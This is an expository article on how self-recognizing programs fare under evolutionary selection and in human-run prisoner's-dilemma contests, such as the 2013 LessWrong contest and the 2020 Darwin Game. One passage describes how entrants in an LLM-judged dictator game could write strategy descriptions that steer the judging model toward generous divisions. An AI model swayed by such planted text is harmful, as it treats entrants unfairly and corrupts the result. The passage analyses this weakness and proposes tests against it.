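In a population of 100, let n be the number of As. Programs don't play against themselves, so each A earns 2(n − 1)/99 − 0.05 and each B earns 2(99 − n)/99 − 0.20. A does better than B if n is at least 47, so it takes 47 mutants to tip the population from B to A and 54 to tip it from A to B. A is stochastically stable because the switch to A takes fewer mutants.

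*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains a shortcut for larger libraries. A strategy is selected in the long run if it is the best response whenever at least half the population uses it. Among competing schemes that always cooperate with their own copies, the one with the smallest payoff penalty passes this test. When half the population uses it, it earns 1 minus its penalty, and no rival can have more than the other half.

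Long-run selection need not favor the scheme with the highest payoff. Suppose A fails to recognize its own copies in 10% of matches, in which case both defect. A population of As now earns 1.75, less than the 1.80 that a population of Bs earns. But A still does better in an evenly split population, and it takes 49 mutants to switch the population from B to A, compared with 52 to switch it from A to B. A is therefore stochastically stable, even though it is less productive. Weidenholzer notes that populations can avoid getting stuck with the less productive strategy if players can move to places where others use the more productive one, or if they imitate successful players under suitable matching rules.

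### Why the long run may never arrive

Suppose the mutation rate is 1%. In a population of 100 Bs, an average of one program per generation switches to A, and selection switches it back in the next. Leaving this state takes 47 or more mutants in the same generation. The probability of this is

C(100, 47) × 0.01⁴⁷ × 0.99⁵³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶,

where C(100, 47) is the number of ways to choose the 47 mutants, and larger numbers of mutants add only about 1%. The average wait is therefore about 2 × 10⁶⁵ generations. At a billion generations per second, this would take more than 10⁴⁸ years. The wait to go from A to B is another 10¹⁴ times longer, which is why A is stochastically stable, but a population that starts at B will stay there for any practical purpose.

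Even a population of ten, where five mutants are enough to tip it from B to A, would take about 41 million generations.

The result is less extreme but equally discouraging under the pairwise imitation model used earlier, where a single mutant can spread against selection by luck. With 100 programs and selection intensity 1, one A among Bs takes over with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Yet in the Markov chain's long-run distribution, the population spends 99.99996% of its time at A. Studies that use a long-run distribution should therefore also report how long the population takes to leave each state.

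The prediction that A wins in the long run also depends on equal mutation rates. Suppose programs mutate 2% of the time in a population of As but only 1% in a population of Bs, perhaps because A's longer text causes more copying errors. The wait to leave A falls to about 2 × 10⁶³ generations, and the population spends about 99% of its time at B. Weidenholzer lists this sensitivity to how mistakes occur as one of three main weaknesses of such models. The others are that the waiting time grows with population size and that adding strictly dominated strategies can change the result, much as the troll programs changed the outcome of some runs in the larger library.

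A population can change quickly if its members are more likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoff less. Kreindler and Young (2011, *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*) studied players who choose between two actions with probabilities that depend on the difference in payoff. Below a critical level of noise, the wait for change grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the wait stays below a limit that does not depend on population size, even if everyone can meet everyone else. They estimate waits of around 20 to 50 periods when players choose the wrong action about 5% of the time at the start.

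For schemes A and B, the same kind of calculation gives a critical error rate of about 8% in a population of Bs. At an initial error rate of 10%, A's share of the population passes one half after about 18 revisions per program. A spreads through a feedback loop in which the first As reduce the disadvantage of choosing A, so more programs choose it by mistake. If the error rate stayed at 10% regardless of the disadvantage, A would take more than 10²⁰ generations to pass one half in a population of 100.

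The noise that makes this change possible also keeps the average payoff at about 1.50 instead of 1.95. Some programs keep choosing B, so the population settles at only 88% A.

### Faster change among neighbors

A scheme that needs less computation can also spread quickly if programs meet only a few neighbors. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines a large population's behavior when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but that evolutionary forces can determine it when interactions are limited to small groups of neighbors.

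To see why, suppose the 100 programs are arranged in a ring and each plays only its two neighbors. A program with one A neighbor and one B neighbor would earn 0.95 on average as an A and 0.80 as a B, so it becomes an A. If two adjacent Bs mutate into As, each has an A neighbor and stays an A, and the B on each side of the pair switches too. The group then grows by two programs per generation and fills the ring after 49 generations.

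At a mutation rate of 1%, two adjacent programs mutate together about once in 100 generations. The move from B to A therefore takes about 150 generations or less, compared with 10⁶⁵ in the fully mixed population. The move does not take longer to start in a larger ring, because As appear and spread in many places at once. Small groups of Bs in a population of As shrink from both ends, so the process doesn't run in reverse.

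The neighborhoods have to be small. If each program plays two neighbors on each side, three adjacent mutants are enough to start the spread, but three adjacent programs mutate together only about once in 10,000 generations. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, likewise found that change is fast on poorly connected networks and slow on well-connected ones, such as random networks. Kreindler and Young note that, in Montanari and Saberi's model, adding more long-distance links to a mostly local network slows change. Such links speed up the spread of a disease, which needs only one contact, but a program switches schemes only when enough of its partners already use the new one.

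A test in which opponents meet at random may therefore be a poor guide to how programs fare when they mostly deal with the same few partners. Researchers should test competing schemes on the network where they will be used, or at least compare their results on a ring and in a fully mixed population.

### Self-recognition that evolved in training

People designed the self-recognizing schemes discussed so far, but Knight and colleagues found that self-recognition can also arise unplanned. Each match in their takeover simulations is 200 rounds of the repeated game. None of the 164 strategies can read code, so a strategy can recognize its copies only by how they play.

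Three of the strategies were trained to take over a population. The researchers filled half of a population with a candidate and the other half with one of about 150 opponents, and used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the candidate's chance of taking over. Two of the strategies, TF1 and TF2, evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that identifies a copy. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. After that, it cooperates only if the opponent has made the same moves. The third, TF3, has no handshake and can cooperate with any strategy that defects no more than a few times.

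The table shows how these ranked among all 164 strategies in populations of 14. An invader starts as a single copy, and a resistor starts with 13 copies against one newcomer.

| Strategy | Rank as invader | Rank as resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy (handshake designed by people) | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 (evolved handshake) | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 (evolved handshake) | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 (no handshake) | 16 | 13 |
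| Always defect | 101 | 102 |

The three strategies with handshakes kept out newcomers more than 99% of the time on average, while a strategy that always tied would keep them out 93% of the time. The best invaders cooperated more widely and did not defect first. Most had learned to maximize their total payoff against many opponents. A handshake helps little when a strategy is rare, because the strategy has few copies of itself to recognize and its early defection can provoke retaliation from all the others.

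Another strategy, Handshake, shows the danger of cooperating forever with any opponent that gives the right signal. It ranked sixth as a resistor, but it survived only 51% of the time against the opponent it did worst against. Collective Strategy starts with the same signal but stops cooperating if its opponent later defects, and its lowest survival rate against any opponent was 92%.

Knight and colleagues attribute the evolved handshakes to training for takeover, since strategies trained for total payoff did not develop them. This is plausible, particularly because a strategy that starts at half the population often meets its own copies. But TF3 was also trained for takeover and developed no handshake. It differed in training with 1% noise, in a smaller population and with half as many internal states, and three training runs are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. Noise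 is a likely candidate because one wrong move can spoil a signal, and the researchers suggest that handshakes may work less well in noisy conditions.

The takeover tests also involved only two strategies at a time and no mutation, so they measure resistance to direct invasions but not to indirect ones.

### The price of strict recognition

Adding CliqueBot to the earlier Markov chain shows how much indirect invasions matter. Suppose the library contains FairBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and one version of CliqueBot, with free reading, a population of 100 programs and selection intensity 1. Each newcomer is equally likely to be any of the three programs absent from the population.

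CliqueBot almost never replaces FairBot directly, because the two defect against each other and FairBot starts with the majority. But CooperateBot can replace FairBot by drift, and CliqueBot can then invade either the CooperateBots or the DefectBots that replace them. On average, CliqueBot takes over a population of FairBots after about 400 newcomers have appeared. The population then remains CliqueBots until about 10²³ more have appeared.

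Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, found that evolution is faster when it can proceed by small steps between intermediate steady states. FairBot populations allow such steps because CooperateBot can survive in them, whereas any newcomer to a CliqueBot population loses from the start. In a direct test of CliqueBot against FairBot, whichever was more common would win, so the test would not reveal this difference.

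CliqueBot is stable, but harmless differences in source code lower its average payoff. If 1% of the programs in a CliqueBot population carry harmless edits, all different, the average payoff falls from 2 to 2 × 0.99², or 1.96. FairBots with harmless edits would still earn 2. If ten versions of CliqueBot each start with a tenth of the population, the average payoff is only 0.2 until one of them wins, while ten versions of FairBot would earn 2 from the beginning.

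CliqueBot also can't be improved gradually. Suppose a new version lowers its cost from 0.20 to 0.05. The new version is scheme A from the earlier example and the old one is scheme B, so in a population of 100, at least 47 programs would have to switch together before the new version could spread. Programmers can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on shared code in advance, as the CloneBot alliance did in the 2020 Darwin Game, or by having programs ignore comments and spaces when they compare texts. Danielson's selfsame cooperators go further and compare only the rule that governs cooperation. Each of these methods lets more variants cooperate, but only code that can't change how a program treats its partners can safely be left out of the comparison.

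## Reading the results of contests between human-written programs

In the models described so far, researchers chose the programs and knew what each one was for. In a contest, people write programs independently and try to win, so the entries also include mistakes, jokes and tricks aimed at the scoring. Contests are therefore useful for seeing what programmers actually submit. But a program's score depends on everyone else's entry, and often on luck, so the list of winners is only a starting point for interpreting the results.

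### One round with visible code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a contest on the forum LessWrong in which each program played a single round against every other. Some of the bots in the eight-program library come from this contest. Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a program that cooperated scored 1 point less and gave its opponent 2 more. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if facing a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that no program would earn more by failing to answer or by making its opponent fail. A participant offered the winner half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

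Twenty-one programs entered. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points from 20 matches, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two 50%. One participant then ran the contest another 100 times, which took about a day, and averaged the scores. The table shows some of the entries.

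| Author | What the program did | Contest score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
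| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50% each | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50% each | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three separate authors | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.06 to 26.12 |

Sy's program was lucky to cooperate in only one of its 20 contest matches, the one against selbram's entry. On average it would cooperate in four, and the chance of it cooperating in one or none is about 7%. With 19 defections, its score of 39 means that ten opponents cooperated with it.

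Random play has one advantage over constant defection. Many entries ran their opponent's code to see what it would do, and a random program can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. Against an opponent that runs it once and copies the result, a program that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + p points, while a constant defector gets 1. Against an opponent that ignores its code, the random program scores p less than a constant defector. Random play therefore does better overall only if more than half the field responds to it like the copying program. It apparently did not do better in this field, because selbram's constant defector beat all the random programs in the reruns.

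selbram had not meant to submit a defector. The program was supposed to mimic its opponent after checking that the opponent handled copies of its own source code properly, a test that would exclude CooperateBots and random programs. selbram expected many opponents to pass, but the program ended up defecting in all 20 matches. There was no plain DefectBot in the contest, and this entry is a fair substitute for one. Of the programs that cooperated with it, a participant found only two that would not always have cooperated with a DefectBot too, and one of those was Sy's random program.

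Quinn's delay was deliberate. An opponent that ran Quinn's program twice needed at least 18 seconds, so it missed the ten-second limit unless it had a timer to interrupt the simulation, as several entries did. When an opponent timed out, it got 0 points and Quinn's program got 1. Mutual defection would have given each of them 1, so the delay lowered rivals' scores without raising Quinn's.

Cooperating with CooperateBots did raise the score of Quinn's program. Some entries, such as Watson Ladd's, cooperated with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot. Quinn's program passed that test and then defected against them. This strategy loses 1 point for each real CooperateBot in the field and gains 2 for each program it fools. Judging by the rerun averages, about seven programs besides the CooperateBots cooperated with Quinn's entry, compared with about five for selbram's. The two extra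 programs added 4 points and the three CooperateBots took away 3, which accounts for Quinn's lead of about one point. A program that reads source code but relies on one fixed test case is easy to fool if other programmers can guess the test.

Quinn was surprised that anyone had submitted a CooperateBot, but at least two of the people who did had thought about it. One had tested CooperateBot against the strategies people described in the discussion before the deadline, and it did fairly well. The other expected most programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot but to have trouble cooperating with each other. Both relied on the public discussion, which focused on ways to achieve mutual cooperation and gave little warning of how many random programs and defectors would enter.

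Some of the more ambitious programs that read source code broke. nshepperd's variation on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran code. HonoreDB's program had portability bugs, so its author hurriedly removed most of what it was supposed to do. The last-placed entry searched its opponent's code for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". It cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot contained none of the three words.

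In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled that many entries used simple text checks of this kind, and that the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. The published results don't support his description of the winner, which acted at random.

The contest provides little evidence about proof-based programs such as FairBot. Before the deadline, one participant pointed out that such an entry would need a theorem prover able to reason about itself and about the opponent's prover, which looked hopeless in ten seconds. In the same discussion, a participant described a practical alternative, the simulating FairBot, five years before Oesterheld's paper on it.

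### Repeated matches with simulation

A second LessWrong contest, in 2014, used matches of 100 rounds. Programs could run their opponent from any history of moves but could not read the opponent's code. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that cooperated throughout got 300 points each. Every program played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest repeated this until one program was left or the survivors tied. The organizer ran this procedure 1,000 times with the same eleven programs, written in Haskell. One participant had two programs in the contest by mistake, an early version and its intended replacement.

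When players know which round is the last, they can defect in it without being punished. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. One participant described a simple program that avoids this by simulating its opponent. The program defects forever once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates its opponent's remaining moves, and it defects immediately if the opponent would defect in round 99 or 100. An opponent could still defect in round 98, but it would gain 2 points in that round and lose 2 in each of the remaining rounds. So no opponent can score more than 300 points against this program, and two copies of it cooperate to the end.

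The leading entries used related methods. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot ran simulations to find out whether their opponent would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot did much the same but never forgave a defection.

| Finished first | Runs |
|---|---|
| CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, tied | 963 |
| TatForTit | 32 |
| CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied | 5 |

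DefectBot and three other programs never got past the first round of elimination. Those three either defected first, which set off long runs of mutual defection, or failed to retaliate consistently.

TatForTit won its 32 runs by defecting just before the end. Against CheeseBot it defected in round 98 and won 298 to 293, and against DavidMonRoBot it defected in round 99 and won 300 to 295. Compared with cooperating to the end, the first defection lowered TatForTit's score by 2 points and CheeseBot's by 7. This eliminated CheeseBot by putting it last of the three remaining programs, though it would be a mistake for a player who wanted as many points as possible. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot in the same way in the final.

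TatForTit survived the first elimination in 36 runs. It won all 32 in which VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot had dropped out, and none of the four in which both remained. The two programs defected against each other almost from the start, and each ended with about 200 fewer points than it would have earned by cooperating.

Most of the programs were deterministic and repeated the same matches in each of the thousand runs, so all the runs followed one of only five sequences of eliminations. The runs show that luck played a small part among these programs, but not how the winners would do against others. The contest is also weak evidence that simulation itself helps, because SimHatingTitForTat, which never simulated anything, had the second-highest average score, behind CheeseBot. It retaliated against defection, which worked nearly as well over 100 rounds.

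### Programs of up to 240 characters

Isaac King ran a contest on the prediction market site Manifold that combined visible code with repeated play. It ended on 27 November, probably in 2023. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, each program was a line of JavaScript that received both players' source code, the history of the match and a function for running code. Matches lasted a random number of games between 1 and 100, so programs had no known last round to exploit. The payoffs were again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a program's match score was its average payoff per game. Each program also played itself.

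Participants submitted 62 programs, and 54 started. King disqualified any program that returned an error or an invalid answer, or that took longer than one second, and restarted the contest without it. That left 42, so nearly a third of the submissions have no score. One of these failed because it simulated another program that shut down the whole contest whenever it detected a simulation, and that other program stayed in and scored 66 points.

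| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 85.5 | 1 |
| Benjamin Cosman's private program | 80.0 | 2 |
| Daniel Filan's private program | 76.7 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 26 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 42 |

Multicore's program ran its opponent three times to predict the opponent's current move and its next two moves if it met two defections in a row. If the predicted moves were cooperation followed by two defections, the program played Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it defected. This rule exploits CooperateBots, defects against DefectBots, and cooperates with programs that retaliate. In the simulations, the opponent faced a Tit for Tat program's code instead of Multicore's, so two simulators could not run each other endlessly.

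The rule is simple, but its success depended on the implementation. King's function for running code differed slightly from the way the real matches ran, so a program could detect a simulation and behave differently in it. Multicore wrote a replacement that looked just like a real match, and fitted it and the rest of the program into the 240 characters. The programs in second and third place included responses prepared for particular opponents. This was possible because each participant could keep only one of up to three programs private, so most of the field was public before the deadline.

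People could bet Manifold's play money on the winner, which also complicated the result. A participant called roma realized that helping a promising program was easier than writing the best one. roma submitted three programs that cooperated only with chosen opponents, and all three helped Multicore's program, though Multicore had not asked for this. A fourth program happened to help as well. If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 84 points. Only Multicore's program scored more, and it would have scored about 81 if its four helpers had each given it 2 points instead of 3. Multicore reran the contest 100 times and found that the order of the top five stayed the same without the helpers' points. Filan, who had no helpers, concluded afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit programs that cooperate only with the likely winner, and to bet on that winner.

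Manifold later announced a three-stage sequel with private entries and asked entrants not to collude. In each stage, new programs would also play those from earlier stages, which everyone could study by then. Multicore found in early tests that the official simulation function often timed out even on simple programs.

The three contests suggest that repetition mattered more than access to code. A constant defector came second in the reruns of the one-shot contest, but DefectBot was eliminated first or finished in the lower half when matches were long enough for opponents to retaliate. The comparison is rough, because the contests also differed in their payoffs, languages and participants. The programs did not cooperate very much overall. About 47% of moves were cooperative in the reruns of the 2013 contest, ignoring crashes, and 42% on Manifold. These shares come from the average scores,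 since with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the average score per game is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves.

### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game* avoids the difficulty of writing code that analyzes code. Participants describe their strategies in a few paragraphs of ordinary English. In each round, one strategy acts as dictator and divides 60 units between itself and a recipient. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both descriptions and works out what division the dictator's strategy implies. The organizer chose this format because they believed the program-based approach had failed, since a program complicated enough to analyze others is too complicated for other programs to analyze.

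Only one side acts in each round, so this game is not a prisoner's dilemma. But every strategy plays both roles, and the value of a payment is logarithmic in its size, so receiving 30 units twice is better than receiving 60 once and nothing once. A dictator that shares only with strategies that would share in return therefore faces a choice similar to FairBot's.

In a small example tournament between strategies written in English, two strategies treated naive cooperators differently, as earlier programs had. "Anti-exploiter", which shares equally with anyone whose strategy is cooperative, gave half to the unconditional giver "friend-to-all". "Conditional-cooperator", which was designed to avoid subsidizing strategies that don't reciprocate, gave "friend-to-all" nothing. This is roughly how FairBot and PrudentBot, respectively, treat CooperateBot. "Anti-exploiter" and "conditional-cooperator"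 gave half to each other. "Tiger" always took everything, and "anti-exploiter" gave it nothing.

The weak point is the model that applies the rules. It reads the recipient's description, so a participant could write one that steers the model towards a generous division regardless of the dictator's strategy. One reader predicted that the game would become a contest in writing such text. The organizer reviews submissions by hand and rejects clear attempts. This should catch crude instructions, but manipulation is harder to distinguish from a strategy that is merely described as kind. The "Anti-exploiter" strategy depends on whether the recipient's strategy could be called kind, cooperative or generous, so a flattering description may work as well as a generous rule. A fair test would run each pair several times, with reworded versions of the same strategies and more than one model.

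### A checklist for judging a contest

1. *Were there enough runs to separate the leaders?* A program that chooses by coin toss in 20 matches has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from its own choices alone, using the 2013 payoffs. If two programs' scores each vary independently by s from run to run, it takes about 8(s/g)² runs before a gap of g between their averages is twice its standard error. For s = 2.2 and a gap of one point, that is 39 runs. Identical entries provide a free check. In 2013 the two coin-tossing programs still differed by 0.45 after 100 reruns, so gaps of that size between random programs mean nothing.

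2. *Did the programs play their own copies?* In 2013 they did not, so a program could defect against itself without losing anything. After the 2014 contest the organizer ran the missing matches, and all seven programs that had ever survived the first elimination cooperated with their copies. Even where self-play counts, it may be only one match in 42, whereas a program that has taken over a population meets almost nothing else. Test an edited copy as well. Multicore's program made sure of cooperating with itself by checking the number that the contest had assigned to its opponent, which an edited copy would not share.

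3. *Did the prize depend on rank or on points?* In Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld explains that prizes for the top places reward risky strategies, and also reward hurting a rival even at some cost to oneself. He guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma contests because there are few cheap ways to hurt anyone. Quinn's delay and TatForTit's late defections suggest that participants will find them. Paying in proportion to points would remove the incentive, but it would also pay people just for entering. Oesterheld's alternative is to split the entrants into two groups, let each program play only the other group, and rank it only within its own. Nobody then gains by harming an opponent, though each program meets only about half as many of them.

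4. *Who loses when time runs out?* The answer determines whether slowing an opponent down is a good strategy. In 2013 it cost the opponent a point and gained nothing, and on Manifold it could remove the opponent altogether. The rules of the sequel would give 3 points to any program whose opponent fails to answer, as much as for exploiting a cooperator. Check whether programs can interrupt a simulation, and whether the results change with a faster computer or a longer limit.

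5. *Would a slightly different field have changed the order?* Given the table of individual matches, one can remove entries and add up the scores again. Without the three CooperateBots of 2013, Quinn's average falls by 6 points to 31.1 and selbram's by 9 to 27.2. BloodyShrimp's program, which cooperated with them, falls by 6 to 28.4 and moves ahead of the constant defector. Adding entries is just as useful, as Knight and colleagues did when they tested Axelrod's conclusions on more than 250 strategies. Look out, too, for entries that exist only to help another.

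6. *What happened to the losers?* In a round-robin contest they stay until the end, and the programs that exploit them keep collecting. selbram's program averaged 1.81 points per match in the 2013 reruns, but it would get only 1 in a population of its own copies, where programs that cooperate with each other would get 2. Elimination, as in 2014, removes the losers but leaves one copy of each survivor, so success never changes how common a program is. Someone who wants to know what would survive can take the average result of each pairing, fill in the missing matches between copies, and run the replicator equation on that table. The alternative is a contest in which successful programs multiply, such as the 2020 Darwin Game.

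## Reading a contest run over generations: the 2020 Darwin Game

In October 2020, a LessWrong member called lsusr collected programs for a contest in which a program's score determined how many copies it had in the next round. Because of this rule, the contest comes closer than any other between human-written programs to testing code-reading under selection.

### The rules

According to *The Darwin Game* (2020), every entry started with 100 copies. There were 54 entries, including about 20 deliberately simple ones that lsusr added, so the population was about 5,400. In each round, the software paired all the copies at random for matches of 100 turns, though participants knew only that there would be between 100 and 1,000 turns. An entry's share of all the points became its share of the population in the next round. If a program scores f on average and the whole population averages f̄, each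 round multiplies the program's share by f/f̄. This is the discrete form of the replicator equation, in which growth depends on the ratio of scores instead of the difference. An entry died out when it had two copies or fewer.

On each turn, both players choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers total 5 or less, each player scores the number it chose. Otherwise both score nothing. One participant pointed out that this is the Nash bargaining game, in which two players must agree how to divide something, and lsusr replied that "prisoner's dilemma" was the name everyone knew.

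Serious entries mostly chose 2 or 3. If we treat 2 as cooperation and 3 as defection, then T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0, as in the earlier examples, but S is 2 instead of -1. A player whose opponent always chooses 3 therefore does best by choosing 2. Two players can each score 2.5 per turn, or 250 per match, by alternating who chooses 3, but they first have to choose different numbers. If both choose 2 or 3 at random until their numbers differ, they waste one turn on average, which lowers each player's score by about 1.5 points.

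Programs had access to their opponent's source code and the current round number. They could also run the opponent's code, but this was risky because lsusr disqualified any program that crashed or never finished. Running it also took time. lsusr calculated that at five seconds per move, a tournament with only ten programs would take more than four years, and guaranteed only that 100 moves in 0.05 seconds would be fast enough. The participant Taleuntum gave up on a simulator partly because of this limit.

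Finally, two copies of the same program automatically scored 2.5 each per turn. lsusr, who had promised to write programs for people who couldn't code, didn't want to build a recognition scheme for each program and also thought it was good design to reward early aggression. Even a program that always chose 3 therefore scored 250 against its own copies. So the contest can't show whether reading code helps a program cooperate with its copies, which was the original reason for studying programs like FairBot.

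### The CloneBot alliance

Before the deadline, a participant called Vanilla_cabs invited others to submit programs built on shared code, called CloneBot. When two CloneBots met, they alternated between 2 and 3. They compared source code and checked the round number to determine which would start with 3, so they wasted no turns. CloneBots were fairly cooperative towards outsiders at first but became steadily more aggressive between rounds 10 and 60.

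The membership check was a looser version of CliqueBot's text comparison, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses to show how reading code creates new equilibria. Each member could add a private section to the shared code. The check ignored its contents but was supposed to ensure it ran only from round 90. By then the alliance expected to have eliminated everyone else, and its members would compete with one another. Without private sections, the members' programs would have been identical and tied, so people who wanted to win would have had little reason to join.

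Vanilla_cabs would go ahead with the plan only if at least six people joined, and ten did. A participant called Measure objected that the plan was a bad equilibrium, because anyone who expected the others to join was better off joining too, even though the members would be back where they started once the outsiders were gone. Measure also asked how surprised people would be if someone got around the check.

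At least three of the ten members tried to exploit the CloneBot code. Vanilla_cabs had left a weakness in an early version to see who would report it, and only one of the three people who saw that version did. The other two, Taleuntum and philh, had planned to exploit it. After Vanilla_cabs fixed it, neither found another, and both submitted genuine CloneBots. Multicore spent more than eight hours on the final version and found a flaw in how it compared texts. Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot passed as a clone while running its own instructions from the first round. philh had estimated a 5% chance that any CloneBot would succeed at this. Of the other nine members, eight submitted CloneBots and one submitted nothing.

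### How the winner used simulation

EarlyBirdMimicBot could also simulate simple opponents. It tried every sequence of 2s and 3s for its next few turns and chose the one that scored the most points. Multicore worried that an opponent's code might be malicious, so the program simulated only opponents whose code passed a very strict simplicity test.

Multicore persuaded two people who had no time to write a proper entry to submit helpers for the simulator to exploit. A helper chose 3 on its first two turns. If its opponent chose 2 both times, the helper chose 2 for the rest of the match. Otherwise it kept choosing 3. EarlyBirdMimicBot could score 298 points against a helper, 48 more than from an equal split.

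In the comments on the final report of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore said that the simulator had run only against these two helpers and had probably been unnecessary. EarlyBirdMimicBot gained little from the helpers because they were only two of 54 entries. In the first round they raised its average score by less than 1% compared with equal splits, and both had died out by round 7.

### The official run

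The table shows how many of the 54 entries were left at various points.

| After round | Entries left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 40 | 23 |
| 50 | 12 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 500 | 3 |
| 1,208 | 1 |

Of the 17 entries that died out in the first ten rounds, 13 were the contest's deliberately simple programs. Some of these had first helped other programs grow. For instance, Silly 0 Bot always chose 0, so a program that always chose 5 against it scored 500 per match. At the start, one opponent in 54 was a Silly 0 Bot, so this raised the program's average score by nearly 2% compared with equal splits. Silly 0 Bot was gone by round 2, but the extra copies its exploiters had gained went on multiplying.

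MeasureBot, written by Measure, led for the first 20 rounds. It detected when an opponent kept choosing the same low number and took the rest. Until round 10, it also gave in to opponents that always chose 3. It exploited a fault in AbstractSpyTreeBot, a simulator whose code was public, and scored up to 500 points per match against it. The exploit attracted a lot of attention, but participants commenting on the report of the first two rounds in *The Darwin Game* estimated that MeasureBot would meet AbstractSpyTreeBot in only about 2% of its matches. MeasureBot also led early in an unofficial run without AbstractSpyTreeBot.

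In that run, Silly 2 Bot, which always chose 2, did surprisingly well at first. It scored 2 per turn against any opponent that never chose more than 3, while more demanding programs often clashed and got nothing. Once most of the aggressive and erratic programs had died out, the others scored close to 250 per match and Silly 2 Bot only 200. At that rate its share falls by a fifth each round, which would take it from 100 copies to two in about 18 rounds.

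EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook MeasureBot between rounds 21 and 40. The CloneBots were becoming more aggressive towards outsiders, who retaliated, while EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with both sides. To see the effect, suppose that 15% of the population are CloneBots, 5% are EarlyBirdMimicBots and 80% are outsiders. Suppose also that a CloneBot and an outsider score only 1.5 each per turn when they meet, while all other pairs score 2.5. Then

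- CloneBots average 1.7 and shrink by 25% per round
- outsiders average 2.35 and grow by 4%
- EarlyBirdMimicBot averages 2.5 and grows by 11%.

It gained by acting as a go-between, as the proof-based FairBot did among the rival schemes discussed earlier. It could do this only because the alliance's check was faulty.

The contest that inspired this one, which the blogger Zvi had described in 2017, went much the same way. Members of an alliance recognized each other by their opening moves, but three of them also secretly cooperated with outsiders. After one round, the three had grown from 100 copies to about 130, while the loyal members had fallen to about 98.

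All eight CloneBots died out between rounds 43 and 49, so their private sections never ran. Two of them contained a secret agreement to keep cooperating with each other after round 90. MeasureBot lasted until round 436. Zvi's BendBot came third, dying out in round 579, and CooperateBot [Insub] came second, dying out in round 1,208. CooperateBot [Insub] starts with 2. If the two players' last numbers added up to 5, it then copies its opponent's last number. Otherwise, it chooses at random between the higher of the two numbers and 5 minus that number. Neither BendBot nor CooperateBot [Insub] read its opponent's source code, so watching the opponent's moves over 100 turns was nearly enough to win.

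### The alternative runs

lsusr also published two runs that went wrong. The first left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake. In the second, called the Mutant Game, each program received its own last move in place of its opponent's, and the round number was always 0.

| Run | CloneBots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Official | All gone by round 49 | EarlyBirdMimicBot alone after round 1,208 |
| Without AbstractSpyTreeBot | All gone by round 60 | Four entries left at round 500 |
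| Mutant Game | Over half the population by round 10 | A CloneBot alone after round 245 |

Leaving out AbstractSpyTreeBot, one of 54 entries, didn't change the leader but changed most of the places below it. EarlyBirdMimicBot again took the lead shortly after round 20. In the report on rounds 10 to 20 in *The Darwin Game*, Multicore comments that the CloneBots lacked critical mass, so their hostility would hurt them more than their opponents. Hostility also hurts the less common side more in the worked example. The report on rounds 21 to 500 lists the survivors as EarlyBirdMimicBot, BendBot, MeasureBot and LiamGoddard, a program named after its author. CooperateBot [Insub], which came second in the official run, died out in round 254.

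In the Mutant Game, the CloneBots grew from 15% of the population to over half in ten rounds. They did this without attacking anyone, because the false round number kept them from becoming more aggressive. They grew because the other programs were reacting to false information about their opponent's moves and had trouble coordinating. CloneBots recognized each other from source code, so their moves still added up to 5. By round 30, the eight CloneBots made up 81% of the population, EarlyBirdMimicBot 19% and three outsiders 0.5%. *The Mutant Game* (2020) reports that the last outsider died out in round 46. The CloneBots' success suggests that reading code is most valuable when programs can't learn much from each other's moves, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

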